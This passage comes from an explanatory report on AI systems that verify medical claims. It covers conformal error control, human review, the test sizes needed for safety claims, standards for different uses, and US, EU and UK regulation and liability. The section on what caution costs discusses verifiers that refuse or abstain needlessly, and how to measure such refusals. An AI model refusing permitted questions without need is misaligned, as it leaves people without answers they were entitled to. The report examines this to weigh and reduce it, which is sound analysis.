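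Conformal methods can also remove doubtful claims from a long answer, so that a chosen share of answers contains no unsupported claim. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested this on general questions that require facts from several documents. The table compares its results with those of Rahali and colleagues.

| Material | Target | Answers with no unsupported claim | What survived |
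|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (Rahali and colleagues) | 90% | 89.8% | 37% of supported claims |
| Biographies (Rahali and colleagues) | 90% | Above 90% | 3% of supported claims |
| Multi-document questions | 95% | 96% to 97% | 4% to 31% of all claims |

An empty answer counts as a success in these tests because it contains no unsupported claims. At the 95% target, between 49% and 90% of the answers to the multi-document questions were empty. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that the guarantee failed when new questions differed from those used for calibration or when the retrieved text contained distracting material. A verifier calibrated on last year's rumours therefore has no guarantee on new ones.

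Marking doubtful sentences wastes less than deleting them. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, used conformal methods to flag sentences in AI-written medical summaries, with the aim that at most 15% of documents would contain an unsupported sentence without a flag. Their rule adds a margin for small samples:

(n / (n + 1)) × observed rate + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ 0.15

The observed rate may be up to 14.8% with 350 calibration documents, but no more than 10.5% with 19. The system met its target on all five types of document by flagging 8% to 24% of sentences. Meeting the same target by withholding whole summaries would have meant rejecting 28% to 84% of them.

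### What human review adds

Passing a claim to a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer catches the verifier's mistake. If a verifier is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers miss 40% of its errors, 2% of the final verdicts will still be wrong. Reviewers may miss more when the error looks well supported, as the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study did.

Bedi and colleagues tested their flags in 75 reviews by three clinicians. Without flags, the clinicians found 50.4% of the important omissions in a summary. With flags, the clinicians and the system together found 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer (about 11 minutes). Much of that gain came from the flags themselves, which alone covered 56.7%. The clinicians' own rate rose to 60.3%, but that increase could be due to chance. An automated check found that the edited summaries had improved by similar amounts with and without flags, so showing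 reviewers a problem doesn't mean that they will fix it.

It is better for reviewers to read the evidence and record their own verdict before they see the verifier's. Developers can also add known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. Both take reviewers' time, which limits how many claims they can check. At the 20 minutes per claim that experts needed in Joseph and colleagues' study, ten people working eight-hour days can check 240 claims a day. A service that receives 10,000 claims a day and abstains on 30% of them would need 125 reviewers.

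### How much testing a safety claim needs

Suppose a verifier makes serious errors, such as supporting a dangerous treatment, at a true rate of r. The chance of seeing none in n independent test cases is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

If a verifier makes no serious errors in n cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its serious error rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 cases without a serious error, the true rate could still be about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error. If one occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim needs about 4,700 cases.

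Published human evaluations are much smaller. Even if each had used a random sample and found no serious errors, the true rate of such errors could still have been as high as the figure in the last column.

| Study | What people checked | Upper bound with no serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | 20 claims | 14% |
| Bedi and colleagues | 46 annotated documents | 6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 70 claims with quotations | 4% |
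| *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* | 100 outputs | 3% |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | 128 claims by a chatbot | 2.3% |
| The *BMJ Open* audit | 250 chatbot answers | 1.2% |

None of these studies is large enough to support a claim that serious errors are rarer than 1 in 100, though none of the teams set out to prove that a system was safe. Checking 3,000 claims at 20 minutes each would take one expert 1,000 hours. A language model could check them faster, but if it catches only 80% of serious errors, the test needs 3,750 claims instead of 3,000, and more if the model tends to miss the same errors as the verifier.

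The cases must also be independent. The *BMJ Open* audit put the same 50 questions to five chatbots, so it has fewer than 250 separate cases. If each topic appears in m versions and the results within a topic have a correlation of c, the effective number of cases is:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

A test with 300 topics in ten wordings each has 3,000 cases. If results for wordings of the same topic have a correlation of 0.5, the test gives only as much information as about 545 independent cases, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%.

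A representative sample may also contain few dangerous claims. If 1% of claims are dangerous, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 30. A verifier that handled all 30 correctly could still fail on nearly one dangerous claim in ten. Developers therefore need a second test set of only dangerous claims, with at least 300 to show a failure rate below 1%. They should report the two results separately, because a set of deliberately hard cases can't show how often errors occur in ordinary use. Realistic tests are fairly rare. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) judged that only 11 of 33 studies that tried to cause errors in medical models used situations a clinician might plausibly meet.

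### Requirements for each step

Some requirements are exact rules that a program can enforce every time, such as requiring a quotation to appear word for word in its source. For others, such as reading a trial correctly, developers can only set a statistical limit on how often the verifier makes mistakes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, recommends a similar division, with formal checks where developers can write an exact specification and conformal methods elsewhere. The table gives tests for the main failures described in earlier sections.

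| Step | Known failure | What the test should require |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the claim | The verifier drops a dose, condition or population | Changing that detail changes the verdict whenever the evidence differs |
| Searching | It misses the best study or uses an old one | It finds the key review or trial at a set rate, and shows the date of the search and of each source |
| Reading a study | It reverses a comparison or answers from memory | Reversing the result in the passage reverses the verdict |
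| Weighing studies | It counts one trial twice | Adding a second report of the same trial doesn't strengthen the verdict |
| Checking sources | It relies on a retracted paper | No retracted paper supports a verdict without a warning |
| Citing | It cites a real paper that doesn't support the sentence | A program finds each quotation in its source, and people agree that a sample of them support the text |
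| Giving the verdict | It sounds surer than the evidence allows | The answer states the population and the certainty, and the error limits hold for each claim type and language |

Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, built a system with strict rules for checking whether a patient's notes support the items on a medical bill. The system must quote the notes word for word whenever it uses them to accept or reject an item, apply the version of the fee rules in force on the day, and record its reason whenever it abstains. On 36 invented cases, one model wrongly approved 5 bills under this system, compared with 14 when it did the whole task alone. Another model made no wrong approvals either way, but got 28 cases right under the system and 35 alone. Strict rules can therefore reduce the number of correct answers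 without making a good model safer, so developers need to measure both wrong approvals and correct answers.

Error rates for verifiers should be weighted by severity. If a minor error scores 1 and a serious one 100, a verifier that makes 20 minor errors in 1,000 claims scores 20. One that makes 5 minor errors and 2 serious ones on the same claims scores 205, although it made fewer errors. Clinicians should set the weights before the test so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result. Serious errors should also have a fixed limit, because enough small improvements can offset a dangerous failure in a weighted total.

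Measuring error rates by claim type and language requires a separate sample for each combination. Five languages and four types of claim make 20 combinations, and ruling out a 1% serious error rate in each takes 300 cases, or 6,000 in total.

The model, prompt, search index and literature all change, and after any change developers should rerun these tests and recalibrate the threshold for abstaining. They should also record which versions produced each verdict, so that they can find every answer affected by a fault. Companies sometimes update commercial models without giving details, and *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* suggests keeping transcripts or a fixed sample of outputs for comparison.

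A verifier that makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 answers would make about 1,000 serious errors in a million answers. Users need an easy way to report harm, and someone must have the authority to switch the verifier off. Many people will never learn that an answer was wrong, so reviewers should also regularly check a random sample of answers.

### Three uses, three standards

| | Triage for experts | Drafts for fact-checkers | Verdicts for the public |
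|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A ranked list of claims to check | A draft with quotations | An answer that people may act on |
| Worst mistake | Ranking a dangerous claim too low | A convincing but wrong draft | Supporting a dangerous claim |
| Main test | Dangerous claims caught within the experts' capacity | Accuracy and time of the final article | Serious errors, and what users understand and do |
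| When in doubt | Move the claim up the list | Leave a visible gap | Abstain and direct the person to help |

Triage can tolerate many false alarms, because experts make the final decision. Reviewers confirmed 32% of Med-V1's guideline flags, which would be good enough for an editor. If a platform has 10,000 new posts a day, 1% of them false, a verifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity will flag 1,080 posts a day, but ten experts can check only 240. The verifier should therefore be judged by how many of the dangerous posts it places in the first 240, and a system that ranks them well may need only modest overall accuracy. Triage is the safest use to start with, provided that experts also check some posts from the bottom of the list.

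Drafting calls for more accuracy than triage, because a wrong draft can mislead the person who edits it. A fact-checker can check a quotation but may not notice that a trial is missing, so the draft should list the searches the tool ran and any contrary studies. Evaluations should compare how quickly and accurately fact-checkers work with and without the tool. A tool that halves the time but doubles the errors in published articles has failed, even if every draft looked good.

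Verdicts given directly to the public need the strictest standard because no expert checks them first. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* puts treatment recommendations and patient-facing symptom assessment in its highest risk group. It recommends first testing such systems silently in real use, with their output hidden from patients and clinicians. A verifier could run this way on real questions while experts answer them separately. A public verifier also needs a trial with users, because silent testing can't show how people will react to the verdicts. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people using capable models still often got the wrong answer.

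On current evidence, a general verifier is ready for triage and for drafts that a professional checks thoroughly. No published human evaluation has included close to the 3,000 cases needed to support direct verdicts on treatment. A narrower public service, such as one that matches questions about routine vaccines to answers experts have already approved, could meet the standard sooner because the claims it checks are more predictable.

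### What caution costs

Abstaining can cause harm by delaying an answer. A person with a new symptom may wait hours for a reviewer, and a rumour may spread across a platform before anyone checks it. When review is slow, the verifier should therefore accept more doubt before it abstains. If the symptoms are urgent, it should send the person to emergency care without waiting for a verdict on the claim.

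People also stop asking a verifier that refuses needlessly. To measure needless refusals, developers can have the verifier record the verdict it would have given each time it abstains, then check how many of those verdicts were right. A vague refusal may even make people more likely to believe a false claim, as ChatGPT's uncertain verdicts did in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment. It is better to give the part of the answer that is well supported, for example that no trial has tested the remedy but that it can interact with blood thinners. If the doubt comes from a missing detail, the verifier can ask for it.

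Abstaining may do the most harm to people who have nobody else to ask. Suppose 1,000 people each submit a claim, and a verifier answers 600 of them with 3% errors. It abstains on the other 400, where it would have been wrong 12% of the time. If a good reviewer takes those 400, abstaining is clearly right. If the service has no reviewers and these people turn to a forum that is wrong 20% of the time, 80 of them get a wrong answer instead of 48. The abstention rule still works if the forum's error rate replaces the reviewer's. Under that rule, the verifier should answer whenever its chance of error is below 20%.

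That doesn't justify publishing weak verdicts, because people may trust a verifier more than a forum and act on its mistakes more often. If a wrong verdict from the verifier does twice as much harm as a wrong forum post, the threshold falls from 20% to 10%, and abstaining on those 400 claims is again the better choice. Developers rarely know either figure, but they can ask users who got no verdict where they went next and what they did.

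## Laws, medical guidance and reporting standards

The United States, the European Union and the UK have no rules written specifically for medical claim verifiers. Whether they regulate a verifier as a medical device depends mainly on what its developer intends people to use it for. Two products with the same model and error rate can therefore be subject to very different rules.

The table shows the most likely reading of the general rules for three such products. The first is a public myth checker that gives every reader the same verdict on cranberry and urinary infections. The second finds and summarises trials for doctors. The third is a chatbot that judges claims about the user's own treatment, such as "Fish oil works as well as the blood thinner I take."

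| Product | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Public myth checker | General information | General information |
| Trial summaries for doctors | Not a device if it meets four conditions, including that doctors can check the basis of its recommendations | Not a device if it only summarises research, but probably one if it applies the research to a particular patient |
| Chatbot that judges the user's treatment | A device, though the regulator may choose not to enforce the rules if the risk is low | A device that needs an independent assessment before sale |

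### United States

US law treats software as a medical device if its developer intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA's 2022 policy on device software excludes searchable reference works and general patient education from that definition, and a myth checker fits these categories well. Another exclusion covers software "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle", as the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) sets out how the agency applies this exclusion. It would cover a checker of claims about walking and fitness, but the cranberry claim is about preventing an infection, so its checker would have to rely on the 2022 policy.

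In 2016, Congress created a separate exclusion for software used by health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information, which includes published trials and guidelines. It must support a professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

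Two of the FDA's examples show how the last condition can determine whether a tool is a device. Both tools search a database of clinical studies and give a doctor a ranked list of treatments for a patient. The cancer tool is not a device because it explains how it selected the studies, identifies the full reports, summarises the strength of each study and points out the ones that best match the patient. The depression tool is a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the best matches. A verifier that shows doctors only its own summary would probably be a device for the same reason.

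The condition also excludes urgent decisions, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the evidence. The FDA bases this exclusion partly on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. But doctors with plenty of time can also be misled, as some were by convincing citations in Chanda and colleagues' study. A tool can therefore meet the legal condition by enabling doctors to review its evidence and still lead them to the wrong decision.

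The FDA is stricter about software for patients. Software that gives recommendations to patients or carers meets the definition of a device, even if it shows its sources clearly. Under existing policies, the agency doesn't enforce the rules for some low-risk functions, but checking a claim about replacing a blood thinner is unlikely to count as one.

In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. In August the FDA (2026) had asked for comments on how to regulate such devices. Its discussion paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance, as Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target*. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, the main ideas are that the FDA would base its expectations on how clinically significant a device's output is and how independently the device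 acts, and that developers would show a device's competence first on benchmarks and then in clinical use, loosely following the way doctors are trained. Under this scheme, the chatbot would probably face stricter tests than the summaries for doctors, because no professional reviews its verdict before it reaches the patient.

### European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), also defines a device by the manufacturer's intended purpose. Official guidance on software, MDCG 2019-11, adds that software must process data for the benefit of individual patients to count as a device. Scientific literature and generic treatment pathways are its examples of what doesn't meet this test. A myth checker and a tool that only summarises trials would therefore normally fall outside the regulation.

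If the summarising tool takes in a patient's details and reports which trials apply, it probably counts as a medical device in the EU. The EU has no equivalent of the US exclusion for tools whose reasoning a doctor can review, so the FDA's cancer example could be regulated as a medical device there while being unregulated in the US.

The regulation's Rule 11 then sets the risk class. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, unless a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or surgery (class IIb), or death or irreversible harm (class III). The blood-thinner chatbot could be in class III, because a patient who stops the drug may have a fatal stroke. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any device in class IIa or above before it is sold.

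Needing that assessment also makes an AI device "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. The developer will then have to manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The main dates for verifiers are now:

| From | Duty under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Chatbots must make clear that they are AI. Publishers must label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |
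| 2 December 2026 | Text generators that were on the market before August 2026 must mark their output so that software can detect it |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must also comply |

Two of these duties already apply to a myth checker, although it isn't a medical device. During the delay to 2028, AI devices are still covered by the Medical Device Regulation, which requires clinical evidence and monitoring after sale. But an AI device already on the market in August 2028 will be exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. Developers often replace language models, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

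The high-risk duties in their present form may never apply to medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving devices to another part of the AI Act (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the high-risk duties would then apply only if the Commission specifically extended them to devices. The doctors' organisation CPME (2026) asked legislators to keep the current arrangement, while the industry body MedTech Europe wants a single set of requirements within the device rules. The July amendment kept devices in their current part of the Act. The Council of the EU reports that Parliament aims to vote on its position on the wider proposal early in 2027.

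### The UK and the problem with intended purpose

Great Britain is outside the AI Act and still uses device regulations from 2002. Under these regulations, much software is in the lowest risk class, and manufacturers certify it themselves. *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), from the UK regulator, the MHRA, states that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. A model that a developer adapts or directs towards medical purposes probably is one.

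This leaves a large gap, because a company that builds a careful chatbot to check claims about patients' treatments must meet the device rules, while a general chatbot can answer the same questions without meeting them. OpenAI's terms prohibit using ChatGPT this way, but people ask it about their treatment anyway. MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, from a programme that tests how to regulate AI devices, acknowledges that the manufacturer's intent doesn't always determine what a language model produces.

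Regulating software by its intended purpose also gives developers who want to avoid regulation a reason not to ask readers about their health. A myth checker that asks whether the reader is pregnant or takes a blood thinner, then adjusts its verdict, may be safer for that reader, but it also starts to look like a device that gives personal medical advice.

### What the World Health Organization recommends

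In January 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published *Guidance on large multi-modal models*, which covers models that can accept several kinds of input, such as text and images. The guidance isn't binding, but it goes further than the laws above in some respects.

WHO asks governments to have a regulator assess and approve models and applications intended for health care, as far as resources allow. Independent auditors should assess the effects of models deployed on a large scale after their release and publish the results, broken down by users' age, race or disability. WHO also wants governments to provide public computing power and datasets to developers who agree to follow ethical principles.

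WHO recommends that developers involve patients and health workers from the start of design. It also says they should build models for well-defined tasks, make them accurate and reliable enough for those tasks, and try to predict indirect effects. It doesn't specify how accurate a model must be. Its recommendation on audits is particularly relevant to verifiers, since a model that is accurate overall can perform much worse for one language or group.

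### What studies and users have to disclose

Reporting standards govern what people write about an AI system. Three are relevant to verifiers.

| Standard | Who should follow it | What they should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| CHART (2025) | Researchers who test chatbots' health advice | The model and version, the route of access, the prompts, the date and place of each query, the full answers and the definition of a good answer |
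| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Researchers who develop or evaluate language models for health care | The data and its dates, the model's settings, the measures of performance, and the background and instructions of any human raters |
| RAISE (2025) | People who build, choose or use AI for evidence synthesis, such as systematic reviews | The tool and version, when and why they used it, the evidence that it suits the task, and its known limitations |

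CHART has 12 main items, which its developers drew up in consultation with 531 people. TRIPOD-LLM has 19, though some apply only to certain kinds of study. Many of the problems in earlier sections concern details that studies should report under these standards, such as whether the researchers used ChatGPT or the API and how much reasoning the model's settings allowed.

RAISE also covers the people who use a tool. Cochrane and three other organisations that produce evidence reviews support RAISE, and in 2025 they issued a joint statement on the use of AI. Under the statement, reviewers remain responsible for the content of their review and must report any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgement. For example, they would have to disclose that a verifier rated the risk of bias in the review's trials, but not that software corrected their spelling.

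None of the three standards sets a pass mark. A study could follow every item in CHART and still report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice in half its answers. Researchers also choose their own definition of a good answer, which can greatly change the failure rate they report. Readers can see such choices when a study discloses them, but compliance with CHART isn't evidence that a verifier is safe.

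### Who pays when a verdict is wrong

It can be hard to hold a publisher liable for bad health advice. An Austrian newspaper recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper containing wrong advice is not a defective product, so the reader could not use the law that makes producers liable without proof of negligence.

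The new EU product liability directive covers software, including AI systems, sold after 9 December 2026. In complex cases, a court may presume that a product was defective if the injured person would find this excessively hard to prove. But according to the directive's preamble, information is not a product. Courts have not yet decided whether a wrong verdict from a chatbot is a defect in the software or merely bad information.

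In the United States, the argument over responsibility is mainly between doctors and developers. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health-care providers' groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because, they argue, the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is persuasive for faults that a doctor can't see, such as a model update that makes the search worse, but weaker when the tool displays the right trial and the doctor doesn't read it.

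### What no rule fixes, and whether one should

No US, EU or UK rule sets a minimum accuracy for medical verdicts given to the public, and a developer can lawfully launch a public myth checker without testing it. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, stated in their instructions, but it gives no figure, and a myth checker isn't normally high-risk. The device rules don't specify how many claims a developer must test, how often a verifier may support a dangerous claim, or when it must abstain.

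The main argument for stricter regulation is that users can't protect themselves. Laypeople struggle to tell good answers from bad ones, and harm from a chatbot's answer usually leaves no public record, so a careless developer may not lose customers. The American Medical Association supports FDA oversight based on a product's risk.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports judging devices by their autonomy and the consequences of an error. But it argues that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Rules that apply only to products with a stated medical purpose could also push people towards general chatbots that nobody has tested for medical use. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some experts question the FDA's authority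 over devices that can do a doctor's work.

If public verdicts had to meet a minimum accuracy, someone would have to decide which answers are correct. If a government agency decided, a verifier's verdicts might have to match misleading pages such as the CDC's on autism and vaccines. Developers could also reach the minimum by avoiding hard claims.

The case for stricter rules is strongest for systems that judge a person's own treatment, because a mistake can injure someone within days. To close the current gap, those rules would have to cover general chatbots that routinely give such verdicts, regardless of their terms of service. For tools that check health myths, a requirement to publish independent test results, including every serious error, would give users more information than a pass mark and give officials less power over the verdicts.
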